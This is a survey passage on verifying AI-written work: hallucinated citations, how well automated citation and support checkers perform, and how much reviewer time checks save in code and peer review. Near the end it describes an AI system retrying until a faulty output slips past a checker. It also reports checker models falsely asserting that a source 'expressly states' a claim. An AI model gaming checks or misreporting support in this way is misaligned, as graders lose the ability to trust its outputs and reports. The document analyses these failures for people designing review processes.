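*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports that EMNLP, another major language-processing conference, accepted more than 100 papers with hallucinated references in 2025. EMNLP has since arranged for GPTZero to screen every reference in every submission. According to GPTZero's announcement, senior program committee members will verify the flagged entries. A paper with any "unverifiable" reference may face rejection, and all its authors may lose the right to submit to EMNLP in 2026 and 2027.

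The word "unverifiable" is worrying because a committee member might be unable to verify a genuine technical report that no database lists, and the announcement describes no appeal. A fair procedure would let authors supply a copy of the work before the conference decided.

All three conferences have people review the references that the tool flags. This corrects false alarms but doesn't catch fakes that the tool passes.

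arXiv's penalty is harsher, but it also requires stronger evidence. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. After the ban, they can post a paper only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted it. A single offence is enough, but decisions are open to appeal, according to longform.social, which reposted a report by 404 Media. The rule requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as hallucinated references or a chatbot's leftover comments to the user. A moderator has to find the evidence and a section chair has to confirm it, as The Next Web explains.

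Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, as Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports. Zhao and colleagues' data, which predate the announcement, support that doubt. arXiv's moderators rejected papers with invented references more often than other papers, but an estimated 78.8% of the invented references still passed moderation. Journals did no better at removing them. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to publication and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained.

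## Real sources that do not support the claim

Finding a cited work in a lookup still leaves three things to check: whether the work is on the topic, whether it says what the text claims, and whether it applies to the case at hand.

Suppose the drainage report cites a hydraulics handbook for the claim that water leaves the hole at the full rate of a × √(2gh). A handbook about pumps would be off topic. A handbook that covers draining tanks but puts the flow at about 0.6 times that rate would contradict the claim. The same handbook might also say that the formula is nearly exact for a smoothly rounded nozzle. The report could quote that sentence accurately and still be wrong, because this tank has a sharp-edged hole.

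### Working links, unsupported facts

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on the first two questions. The models searched the web and wrote reports with links to their sources. A program paired each sentence with its link and downloaded the page. An AI checker then judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the sentence.

For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of the links worked. Far fewer citations supported the claim, ranging from 24% for OSS-120B to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 had almost no broken links, and 94% of the pages it cited were on topic, but only 48% supported the claim.

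The other 52% were not all misrepresentations. The checker answered yes if the page supported or was consistent with the facts, and no if the page contradicted them, didn't mention them or left the checker uncertain. The program also applied a link at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence without its own link, so a model's introductory remarks could count against it. Onweller and colleagues adjusted the checker after reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgments by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with the reviewers. The figures are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often a citation misleads.

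Support also fell when models searched more. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support rate dropped from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. The rates for working links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout, so a grader could not have detected the drop from either one. The paper does not report how many citations each figure is based on, and some of those numbers may be small.

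### A rejected argument reported as the court's holding

*LegalCiteTrust* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined AI-written research reports on Chinese law. One report cited a real appeal judgment about a family property agreement. One party had argued that a clause transferring a right to use land was a gift contract and that the gift could be revoked. The court rejected this argument because the clause was part of a larger agreement and could not be read separately. But the report stated that the court had treated the arrangement as a gift contract.

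A lookup would find this judgment, which is on the right subject. A search for "gift contract" would also succeed, because the words appear in the party's argument. Someone would have to read the court's answer to that argument to see the error.

Another report claimed that a gift of real estate in a divorce agreement is exempt from the usual right to revoke gifts, citing Article 186 of China's Contract Law. That article lets donors revoke a gift before transferring it, with a few exceptions. Divorce is not one of them, so if anything the article supports the opposite conclusion.

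Li and colleagues scored each citation from 0 to 1 on three measures: existence, fidelity (whether the report describes the source accurately) and applicability (whether the source supports the particular claim). Seven AI systems wrote reports on 72 tasks. Their average scores were 0.86 to 0.94 for existence, 0.92 to 0.96 for fidelity and 0.89 to 0.92 for applicability. A citation could earn half credit, for instance if the report left out a key condition, so an average of 0.90 does not mean that 10% of citations were bad.

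Most citations were to statutes and other written rules. Only one system, Qwen_DR, cited enough court cases for a useful measurement. Its 158 cases averaged 0.77 for existence, 0.80 for fidelity and 0.83 for applicability.

Even those last two scores are probably too high. A case that can't be found seems to receive full marks for fidelity and applicability, because there is nothing to compare it with. For example, the only case GPT-5 cited scored 0 for existence and 1 for the other two measures. If the same happened with all 37 of Qwen_DR's missing cases, its 121 real cases averaged only about 0.74 for fidelity and 0.78 for applicability.

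This scoring rule may also explain why scores fell in a separate test. An AI model revised a set of reports after being told which citations did not exist. It removed nearly all the nonexistent cases, yet the average fidelity of the cited cases fell from 0.81 to 0.78 and their applicability from 0.83 to 0.76. Removing the nonexistent cases also removed their full marks. Without those marks, both averages are between 0.76 and 0.79 before and after the revision. Checking whether cases existed did little to improve how the reports used the real ones.

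Feedback on all three measures raised the overall citation score from 0.74 to 0.89, compared with 0.81 for feedback on existence alone. But the revised reports cited 74 cases instead of 146, so some of the gain came from citing less. The same scoring method supplied the feedback and graded the result, which probably favoured the revised reports.

### Testing checkers on known errors

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested how well AI models detect unsupported citations when the cited authority is real. Verma took citations from US court opinions and lawyers' briefs and altered some of them, either by replacing the case with an unrelated one or by changing only the page number. Each model received the paragraph containing the citation and the text of the cited page, or the whole case if the citation gave no page, and had to decide whether the cited text supported the claim.

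The 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% of those in briefs.

One altered citation gave page 371 of a case as the source of a quotation about reading a company's statements in context. The quotation is on page 364, and page 371 describes competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported its decision with a sentence that isn't on the page. It gave similar false assurances for about two thirds of the wrong pages it missed, such as claiming that the page "expressly states" the point. Graders should therefore open the source before accepting a checker's explanation.

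Verma then told the models, in a stricter prompt, to look for any quoted words on the page and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic. The table shows the results on court opinions for five of the configurations.

| Model | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations flagged | Wrong pages caught, stricter prompt | Valid citations flagged, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |
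| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 11.9% | 77.9% | 36.4% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 77.5% | 49.3% |

Verma concludes that the stricter prompt made the models more likely to flag any citation, rather than better at telling wrong ones from valid ones. That fits Gemini 2.5 Flash well but Claude Opus 4.6 poorly. With the stricter prompt, Opus caught 15 percentage points more of the wrong pages and flagged only one point more of the valid citations. If 50 of 1,000 citations gave the wrong page, Opus would catch about 26 of them with this prompt and raise 48 false alarms, while GPT-4o would catch about 39 and raise 468.

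Some of these errors can be caught without an AI model. When GPT-5 missed a wrong page in a passage with a direct quotation, the quoted words were absent from the page 92% of the time. A text search that allows for brackets and omissions in the quotation would have found that.

A wrong page in the right case is also a fairly mild fault, and Verma doesn't claim that the alterations mirror the mistakes AI systems make. The alterations test whether a model reads the page or just recognises the topic. In a small extra test, Verma replaced the cited case with one that the cited case criticises or declines to follow. Verma suggests that these substitutions may be harder to detect than wrong pages, but the models caught 68% to 100% of them with the original prompt. The comparison is weak because there were fewer than 40 examples of each type.

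Giving a checker search tools may not solve the problem. According to Verma, the benchmark *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found that such checkers were still weakest on wrong page references and misrepresented content.

### How a support checker works

Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, studied automated checkers for AI-written answers about scientific papers. Their main checker, a small language model called AttrScore-3B, works in four steps:

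1. A program splits the answer into sentences and pairs each one with the passage it cites.
2. It divides the passage into overlapping windows of 600 characters.
3. The model gives each window a score from 0 to 1, its estimate of the probability that the window supports the sentence.
4. The program keeps the highest score and flags the citation if that score is at or below a threshold.

One answer included the claim that a method of training language models might need a further training stage to work well, but the cited passage only compared the method with an alternative. The system found no support for the claim there or in the other passages it had, so it marked the citation as unverified and left the sentence for a person to review.

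A checker that reads only the start of a source will miss support further on. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) reports 14 claims that a checker scored as unsupported, although two human annotators both found support for them. In all 14, a cited passage was longer than the 1,500 characters the checker read. Onweller and colleagues cut each page to 5,000 characters for their relevance check, which could have caused similar mistakes.

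### The error rate depends on the checker

Goo and colleagues ran five checkers on the same AI-written answers. The most lenient checker rated about 3% of the citations unsupported, and the strictest rated about 18%.

Tests on 208 human-labelled pairs of claims and passages explain much of the difference. AttrScore-3B, the most lenient checker, accepted 90% of supported claims but rejected only 54% of unsupported ones. DeBERTa-NLI, the strictest, rejected 97% of unsupported claims but accepted only 25% of supported ones. Much of the 18% therefore probably consists of sound citations.

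The checkers also disagreed about which citations to flag. The published rates imply that, in a sample of 300, AttrScore-3B flagged 13 citations and GPT-4o flagged 20, but only five were flagged by both. DeBERTa-NLI flagged 53. The three pairs of checkers scored between 0.27 and 0.30 on the paper's measure of overlap, where 1 means identical lists.

Part of that disagreement comes from a difference in strictness. DeBERTa-NLI's list of 53 citations included nine of the 13 on AttrScore-3B's list, and including all 13 would have raised the overlap score to only 0.39. But strictness can't explain why AttrScore-3B and GPT-4o shared only five citations, since their lists were closer in length. A grader who switched between those two checkers would review mostly different sentences.

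Comparisons with people give mixed results:

- In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), each clinical claim came with a verbatim quotation. An AI checker agreed with two annotators on 91% and 89% of 70 pairs, and the annotators agreed with each other on 91%.
- In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three AI checkers agreed with human annotators on 80% to 95% of claims.
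- In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers checked 80 claims, and an AI checker agreed with them on only 69% when the question was whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements, the checker accepted a claim that the researchers did not.

Some of the variation may arise because judging a short quotation is easier than finding the evidence in a long source. Experts also disagree with each other. In *LegalCiteTrust*, the AI checker agreed with the main expert's fidelity label for 88% of a sample of statute citations, while a second expert agreed for only 80%. But the checker had an advantage because the main expert had helped write its rules.

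### A threshold with a guarantee

Goo and colleagues accept that the checker is imperfect and try to limit how many unsupported citations it misses. Their method, conformal calibration, sets the checker's threshold using citations that people have already labelled as unsupported.

Suppose a grader has 99 citations labelled as unsupported and wants to catch 90% of future ones. The grader sorts their scores from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as the threshold, and the checker flags any citation that scores at or below it. If a new unsupported citation resembles the 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among theirs, so the checker has at least a 90% chance of flagging it. With n labelled citations, the threshold is the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.

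When the new citations resembled the labelled ones, the method met its target of catching 90% of unsupported citations. At the same threshold, it flagged only about 3% of citations in answers from OpenScholar and about 6% in answers from PaperQA2, both AI research systems, which left little for people to read.

But the labelled citations were easy to reject. Each paired a claim with an irrelevant passage from the same paper, and the checker gave these pairs an average score of 0.20. Goo and colleagues also tried 71 harder pairs, in which the passage was on topic but contradicted the claim. These averaged 0.50, and the threshold meant to catch 90% caught only 37% of them. Raising the threshold enough to catch 90% made the checker flag about 46% of all citations in the AI-written answers. The 71 pairs are close to a worst case, so the difficulty of catching real errors probably falls between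 the two sets.

The paper's remedy is to recalibrate the threshold on the system being checked, by labelling at least 200 of its flagged citations. But the sample also has to include citations that the checker passed. Every flagged citation has a score at or below the old threshold, so a threshold calculated from flagged citations alone can never be higher than the old one. Including passed citations takes more work, because most of them will be sound. The method met its target on average with as few as 25 unsupported examples, but if one citation in 20 is unsupported, finding 25 means labelling about 500.

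The system can also repair some citations. When it flags one, a word-matching program looks for a better passage among the other sources, and the checker then tests that passage. In a benchmark with known answers, the program ranked the right passage first 69% of the time. But in the AI-written answers, most of the truly unsupported claims had no better passage to cite. Where safety is critical, Goo and colleagues advise against relying on the system alone and want experts to review the flagged sentences.

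### What a reader can find by opening the source

Finding many support errors takes effort more than expertise. A careful general reader who opened the sources could see that page 371 is about casinos, that Article 186 doesn't mention divorce, or that a web page gives a different date from the report. The gift argument that the court rejected takes longer to check, because the reader has to follow the judgment to the court's answer and separate the parties' claims from the decision. That requires patience and access to the text, which is in Chinese, but little legal training.

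Other errors can't be found by reading the source, however carefully. A later court may have overruled a precedent that says exactly what a brief claims. The precedent may also come from a court whose decisions aren't binding in this case, or its facts may differ in a way that matters legally. Verma lists these among the things lawyers weigh but leaves them out of the test, so even a perfect score would not rule them out.

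Article 186 illustrates both kinds of error. Anyone can see that it doesn't contain the claimed exception for divorce, but to decide whether the claim is correct anyway, they would need to know where else in Chinese law such an exception might be. A lawyer would also know that China replaced the Contract Law with a new Civil Code in 2021, which the text of the article doesn't mention.

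## How much human grading the checkers remove

Lawyers, mathematicians and software maintainers have little time for grading, and a checker can save some of it. It can reject a whole output before anyone reads it, as a test suite does with a patch that fails. It can also let the reader skip part of an output, as when a mathematician reads a formal statement and relies on Lean to check the proof. Rejection saves all the grading time for outputs that fail the check, while skipping can save part of the time for every output that passes.

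### The workload formula

The table defines the quantities that matter and gives each an assumed value for a worked example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of outputs | 200 |
| t₀ | Average time to grade an output without a checker | 30 minutes |
| q | Share of outputs the checker flags | 0.4 |
| t_a | Average time to settle a flag | 5 minutes |
| t_g | Average time to grade an output the checker did not flag | 30 minutes |
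| S | Time to set up the checker, including writing its specification | 10 hours |

Without a checker, grading takes N × t₀. With one, it takes

S + N(q·t_a + (1 − q)·t_g)

The saving is the difference between the two. Splitting t₀ into q·t₀ + (1 − q)·t₀ and collecting terms gives

saving = N[q(t₀ − t_a) + (1 − q)(t₀ − t_g)] − S

The part with q is the time saved on flagged outputs, and the part with 1 − q is the time saved on all the others. Setting the saving to zero gives the number of outputs at which the checker breaks even:

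N = S / [q(t₀ − t_a) + (1 − q)(t₀ − t_g)]

If the expression in square brackets is zero or negative, the checker never pays for itself, however many outputs there are.

In the example, grading takes 100 hours without the checker and 76.7 hours with it: 10 for the set-up, 6.7 for the flags and 60 for the outputs that passed. The expression in brackets, the time saved per output, is 0.4 × 25 = 10 minutes, so the checker makes up for its 600 minutes of set-up after 60 outputs. If a pass also lets readers skip a third of the work on each remaining output, t_g falls to 20 minutes and the total to 56.7 hours.

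The real saving may be much smaller, because a person might have rejected the flagged outputs quickly anyway. Suppose those outputs would have taken 15 minutes each to grade and the others 40. The average across all outputs is still 30 minutes, but t_g is now 40, and the total with the checker rises to 96.7 hours. The checker then reduces the total work by only about 3%, even though it removes 40% of the outputs.

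The formula also counts everyone's hours equally. If a security engineer spends 10 hours writing tests that save a junior programmer 20 hours of reading, total hours fall, but the engineer, whose time is scarcer, has lost 10.

### Tests removed 44% of METR's patches

METR's study of maintainers, which compared their decisions with test results, gives enough detail to work out q. Five models attempted 95 tasks, which makes 475 patches. The maintainers reviewed 296 of them, including 31 that had failed the tests, so 265 had passed. The tests therefore removed about 210 patches, or 44%. (METR excluded about 2% of the patches because they were corrupted, so the true number may be closer to 200.)

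The 265 patches that passed still needed careful reading. METR's averages imply that the maintainers rejected about 165 of them, or roughly half after allowing for noise in their decisions. Without the tests, the maintainers would have had to read nearly five patches for each one they accepted, instead of fewer than three.

The share of outputs removed also depends on the model. The tests rejected about 68% of the patches from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the oldest of the five models, but only about 34% of those from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest. Results for formal proofs vary in a similar way. Lean rejected 87% of attempts in one test of 2025 models, but a specialised system soon solved nearly all the problems in a different set. When almost every output passes, removing the failures saves graders very little work, and any further saving has to come from what they can skip when reading the outputs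 that pass.

These are counts of patches, so the saving in hours could be smaller or larger than 44%. METR asked its maintainers to record how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the patch themselves, but its report includes neither figure.

### Two citation tools and the cost of a missed reference

With a citation lookup, people usually check the references it flags and skip the ones it passes. The time spent grading passed references, t_g, is therefore close to zero, and nearly all the human work is checking flagged ones. Flagging fewer references saves more time but lets more bad ones through.

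The tools that Badalova and Mayr compared on 104 references, 33 of them problematic, illustrate the trade-off. The hours below are based on an assumed three minutes to check each reference by hand.

| Method | References to check by hand | Assumed hours | Problematic references missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything by hand | 104 | 5.2 | 0 |
| RefChecker | 68 | 3.4 | 1 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 38 | 1.9 | 15 |

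RefChecker removes about a third of the human checking, and HalluCiteChecker removes almost two thirds. RefChecker requires 30 more checks than HalluCiteChecker, which take an hour and a half, but it catches 14 more problematic references. The extra time is about six minutes per additional reference caught, which seems worthwhile when a single invented reference can get a paper rejected.

Each extra catch takes much more checking when problematic references are rare. If only 10 references in 1,000 were problematic and the tools kept the same error rates, RefChecker would require about 227 more checks than HalluCiteChecker to catch about four more problematic references. That is more than 50 checks, or nearly three hours, for each extra catch. A conference might still do this much checking for papers it is about to accept, but it would be hard to justify for every submission.

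### What studies of code review have counted

Data on the hours of grading that checkers save is much harder to find than counts of the outputs they filter out. The longest record of time spent on review comes from continuous integration (CI), in which a service builds a project and runs its tests on every pull request (a proposed change to the code). If tests save reviewers time, projects that adopt CI should spend less time on review.

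Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik (2020), in *The silent helper*, studied 685 GitHub projects that had adopted the CI service Travis-CI. Developers discussed pull requests less after adoption, but not because they updated them less often. Cassee and colleagues conclude that developers did the same amount of work with less communication. Reviewers may have spent less time on review, or they may have read just as carefully and had fewer comments to write.

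Review bots, which comment on code automatically, seem to have a similar effect. Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues (2021) found that after adopting them, projects merged more pull requests each month and their developers communicated less.

CI also influences which changes get attention. Rahman and Roy (2018), in *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews*, examined about 578,000 automated builds and found that a successful build was more likely to attract new reviewers to a pull request. A developer quoted in *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time* (2023) said that "we do not even start reviews before CI is green", meaning before the tests pass, so that team used its tests as a first filter. In 58% of the study's 578 quotes on this subject, the person quoted agreed that CI affects code review, and in 15% the person said it has no influence.

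Studies still often count comments instead of measuring time. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) defines effort as the number of comments and reviews, on the grounds that this directly reflects the demand on maintainers' attention. But these counts miss the time people spend reading without writing anything. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents, and only about 16% had a recorded review involving a person. The paper warns that maintainers may have inspected some of the others without commenting.

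### Experiments that timed reviewers

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes a controlled experiment in which researchers planted faults in small programs and recorded what developers did in their code editor while reviewing them. The researchers analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers. A third of the reviews started from scratch, a third from a review by ChatGPT running GPT-4, and a third from an ideal review that listed every planted fault. The developers believed the ideal review was also automatic, but the researchers had written it and used ChatGPT only to rephrase it.

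Neither kind of ready-made review saved the developers time. Even with a perfect list of faults, they apparently still felt they had to read the code.

Starting from ChatGPT's review did not help the developers find more of the planted faults either. ChatGPT's review listed 42% of the faults on average, but the developers' final reviews listed a median of 50%, whether they started from ChatGPT's review or from scratch. When they started from ChatGPT's review, they kept most of its comments and concentrated on the lines it mentioned. Together, those reviews covered 371 different lines of code, while the reviews written from scratch covered 484.

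GPT-4 is an old model, and a list of faults helps readers decide where to look, whereas a Lean check lets them skip the part it has proved sound. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adding comments does not by itself shorten a review, but it provides little evidence about how much time a mathematician saves by skipping a checked proof.

Meta found signs that automated suggestions can lengthen a review. In a randomized trial described in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), some engineers saw AI-written fixes for the problems reviewers had raised. Total time in review, including code authors' corrections, was 3.0% higher with the fixes, though the difference could be due to chance (p = .095). In a second trial, reviewers saw the fixes only if they expanded them, and Meta found no increase. A checker that prints a long report on every output could also slow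 grading, so it makes sense to show the verdict first and the details on request.

Reviewers also repeat some checks themselves. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 people ranked eight review activities by time spent, with 1 for the most. Running the code or trying it out rose from an average rank of 5.98 for pull requests written by people to 4.91 for those written by AI, while writing feedback moved down the list. Ranks can't show whether the total time changed, but they suggest that many reviewers of AI code don't skip their own checks because of earlier ones.

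### When code arrives faster than people can review it

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed record of how a company handled a large volume of AI-written code. The company, a mid-sized software firm, set out in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The analysis covers 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

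By the end, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them. The company filled much of the gap with AI reviewers. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%.

Total human work went up despite this apparent saving. If 68% of 3.1 times as many pull requests had a human review, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many as before. Each one received less attention, though. The share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approving about twice as many without comment.

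After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. This is elapsed time, so a pull request that waited two days for ten minutes of review counts as two days. He and colleagues caution that the difference may reflect complexity they could not measure.

At the peak, the slowest tenth of pull requests on which a person commented took more than about 114 hours from first commit to merge, up from about 63 hours before the increase. In 2026 the figure was still about 73 hours. Average speeds recovered mainly because more pull requests were merged without a person commenting on them.

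Quality did not visibly drop. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But He and colleagues had no data on production incidents or long-term maintenance, and many security flaws would not show up in these measures. The AI reviewers also weren't fixed-rule checkers, so the case is better evidence of what happens when output outgrows review than of how much human work a test suite saves.

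Evidence from other projects is mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that pull requests written by AI agents spent less time in review than those written by people and received fewer comments, even per line of code. Often the only person who reviewed them was the one who had asked the agent to write them. A study cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-generated code, whereas He and colleagues found no difference in rounds.

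Some of the disagreement probably comes from who reviews the work. A pull request merges quickly if nobody independent looks at it, and slowly if it has to wait for a busy colleague. A short review time can therefore mean either that checking has become efficient or that people have stopped doing it.

### Changes that skip human review

Meta lets some code changes merge without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that combines fixed rules, a model that predicts risk, an AI reviewer and automatic tests. A change that passes every stage can merge automatically, and people review the rest.

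The limit on predicted risk depends on who or what wrote the change. By default, a change written by a person qualifies only if its risk is among the lowest 5%. For AI tools the limit is the lowest 20%, or the lowest 50% if Meta has approved the tool and it has a good record. An AI tool must also have caused no production incidents in the previous 60 days. Some automatic edits, such as renaming something throughout the code by a fixed rule, need no AI review of each change because engineers have approved the rule itself. In the formula, that approval counts once, as S, and both t_g and t_a are then almost zero.

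Adams and colleagues report that RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The median review time, again measured as elapsed time, was 35% shorter than for changes that people reviewed. If we assume that a person would have spent ten minutes on each merged change, RADAR saved about 55,000 hours.

Engineers undid RADAR's changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR's changes caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. These figures show that a company can find a large group of changes for which skipping review seems to do little harm. A grader without Meta's long records of past changes and incidents would find it harder to identify such a group. The figures do not show that RADAR's checks are better than human review, because they come from Meta and RADAR deliberately selects the safest changes.

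### Screening papers before peer review

Conferences have an even clearer need to reduce human reviewing. Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 21,575 in 2025 to 30,709 in 2026. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) estimates that reviewing the 2026 submissions took about 184,000 expert hours, assuming three reviews per paper and two hours per review. About three quarters of that time went to papers the conference rejected.

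Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a different process. For every 1,000 submissions, an AI screening step returns 200 that are badly written or contain basic errors. Reviewers then rank short summaries of the other 800, and only the best 300 papers get three full reviews each.

The screening step removes 20% of the papers but saves only about 11% of the reviewing hours. Twenty reviewers rank each summary, and each reviewer takes about an hour to rank a batch of ten. Ranking 800 summaries therefore takes 1,600 hours, and ranking all 1,000 would take 2,000. The full reviews take 1,800 hours either way, because the same number of papers reaches that stage. The total is 3.4 hours per submission with the screening and 3.8 without it.

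In the current process, where every paper gets three full reviews, removing the same 20% would save 1.2 of the 6 hours per submission. A first-pass checker is therefore most useful when the next stage takes a lot of reviewers' time, and less useful when a quick ranking already reduces the experts' workload.

All these hours are based on assumed reading times rather than a trial. Arbuzov and colleagues think the main benefit of screening is that it keeps flawed papers from reaching the final stage just because their summaries look good, but the simulation can't show this. They treat the screening as optional.

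*Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) argues for screening medical manuscripts to reduce delay, most of which it attributes to finding reviewers. In 2017, editors had to send an average of 2.7 invitations for every review someone agreed to write, and authors typically wait about 13 weeks for a first decision. Medical editors take about 11 days on average to reject a paper without sending it to reviewers. Automatic screening could give more authors a quick answer. The paper claims that fewer manuscripts would enter the slowest stage, but it doesn't promise a particular turnaround time.

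A large trial at the AI conference AAAI added AI reviews instead of using them to remove papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that 53.9% of the authors and committee members who answered a survey found the AI reviews useful. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. A useful extra review may improve decisions, but it also adds to the amount people have to read.

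### Writing the specification

The set-up time S can exceed the time the checker saves, especially when N is small. Suppose a referee would need 40 hours to check a proof, but only four to check a formal statement and its definitions. Formalizing this single proof saves time only if it takes less than 36 hours, and writing a formal proof by hand often takes far longer.

An AI system can reduce S by doing most of the translation. But if it also writes new definitions, the referee has to read those too, which increases t_g. The expert who reviewed the AI-written proof of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem needed a week, although a referee checking only whether the theorem was true might have finished sooner.

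Security tests require similar human effort. LSCBench's experts spent 20 to 45 minutes reviewing each of its 150 scenarios, or 50 to 113 hours in total. That time is well spent on a benchmark that many developers will use, but a company with one small program to grade might do better to pay a security engineer to examine it directly.

The work of setting up a checker matters least when one specification serves many outputs. Lean can check a thousand attempted proofs of a theorem against one trusted statement of it, and a citation lookup needs no new specification for each paper. Tests for a programming task work for every patch to that task, but usually not for the next task.

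### Settling false alarms

The five minutes assumed for settling a flag would be enough if every flag were right. When a flag is wrong, the grader usually has to go on and grade the output as well. If it takes t_s to examine a flag and a share f of flags are false alarms, the average cost of a flag is

t_a = t_s + f·t_g

In the worked example, t_s is 5 minutes and t_g is 30, so if half the flags were false, t_a would rise to 20 minutes. The total would rise from 76.7 to 96.7 hours, and the checker would save only 3.3 hours. It would save no time once about 58% of the flags were false.

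Such rates are realistic, since more than half of RefChecker's flags were false alarms. RefChecker could still save time because the references it passed needed no further work. If people still had to grade every passed output in full, a checker with the same rate would take more time than it saved, unless people could settle its flags very quickly.

Graders can avoid this work by discarding every flagged output unread, which makes t_a zero but also loses the good outputs among them. Doing so is reasonable when an AI system has produced 50 attempts at one problem and the grader needs only one correct answer, but it is unfair when each output is somebody's paper.

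### More outputs to grade

A checker that removes a fixed share of outputs can't keep up for long if the number of outputs keeps growing. If the number grows by a factor of g, the checker has to remove a share of 1 − 1/g to leave people the same number to grade. NeurIPS submissions grew by 42% in a year, so a filter would have needed to remove about 30% of them to cancel that growth. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a filter would have needed to remove 68% of the pull requests, or about half after accounting for the increase in reviewers.

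AI writing tools are the obvious cause of this growth. Automatic checking may also have added to it, since people who expect a quick verdict have less reason to check their own work before submitting it, but neither case shows that it did. Meta seems to have anticipated a similar problem, because it limits how many changes each AI tool can merge automatically in a day so that no single tool floods the queue.

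Because automated checks take few resources to run, an AI system can keep trying until an output passes. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 10% of faulty outputs and the system can produce only faulty ones. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, after five attempts and 88% after 20. The checker may have rejected nearly all the attempts, but the grader still has to read a faulty output, which is now marked as passing. A grader who sees only the final submission should therefore ask how many attempts came before it.

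## Which remaining errors need a specialist

A person can catch a fault that the checker missed, but only if they can recognize it. Specialists have little time, so it helps to know which faults a less qualified reader could find with more time or better instructions.

An experiment can separate the two kinds of error. One group of readers with sound general training looks for a known fault, and a similar group does the same with more time, a checklist or a pointer to the right place. If more readers in the second group find the fault, it was effort-limited for those extra readers. If most still miss it even when looking directly at the faulty line, they probably lack the knowledge to recognize it.

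The pointer must not explain the fault, because an explanation would give readers the knowledge they lack. Whether readers may look things up also matters, because a search could turn up the discharge coefficient missing from the drainage report.

### Developers looking for vulnerabilities

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, ran a similar test. They asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' vacations. For 80 reviewers, the code allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types part of a database command where the program expects ordinary data. For the other 66, the code accepted a negative number that would give the user an unfair benefit. Checking the input would fix either fault.

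The researchers did not mention security before the first review. Afterwards they told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what or where it was, and let those who had missed it look again.

| Fault | Reviewers | Found at first | Found after the warning | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 (16%) | 15 (19%) |
| Unchecked negative number | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 (11%) | 45 (68%) |

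Nearly half of the reviewers who had missed the SQL injection found it after the warning. They knew about the attack but had not been looking for it, so they could have found it with more effort. Those who never found it mostly blamed a lack of knowledge or experience.

The negative-number vulnerability is harder to classify, because most reviewers never found it even though understanding it takes no security training. They attributed missing it to inattention or a focus on other things more often than to a lack of knowledge, and eight had mistaken an ordinary bug for the vulnerability. A general warning may have been too little help, and pointing reviewers to the line that reads the number would have been a better test. The experiment also had no group that reviewed the code twice without a warning, so a second reading alone may explain some of the gains.

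A later experiment assigned the instructions at random. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, gave 150 developers 160 lines of Java code for registering users and told them to assume that the code passed all its tests. The code had two vulnerabilities. It wrote the user's email address and password to a log file after a database error, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, which attackers can break.

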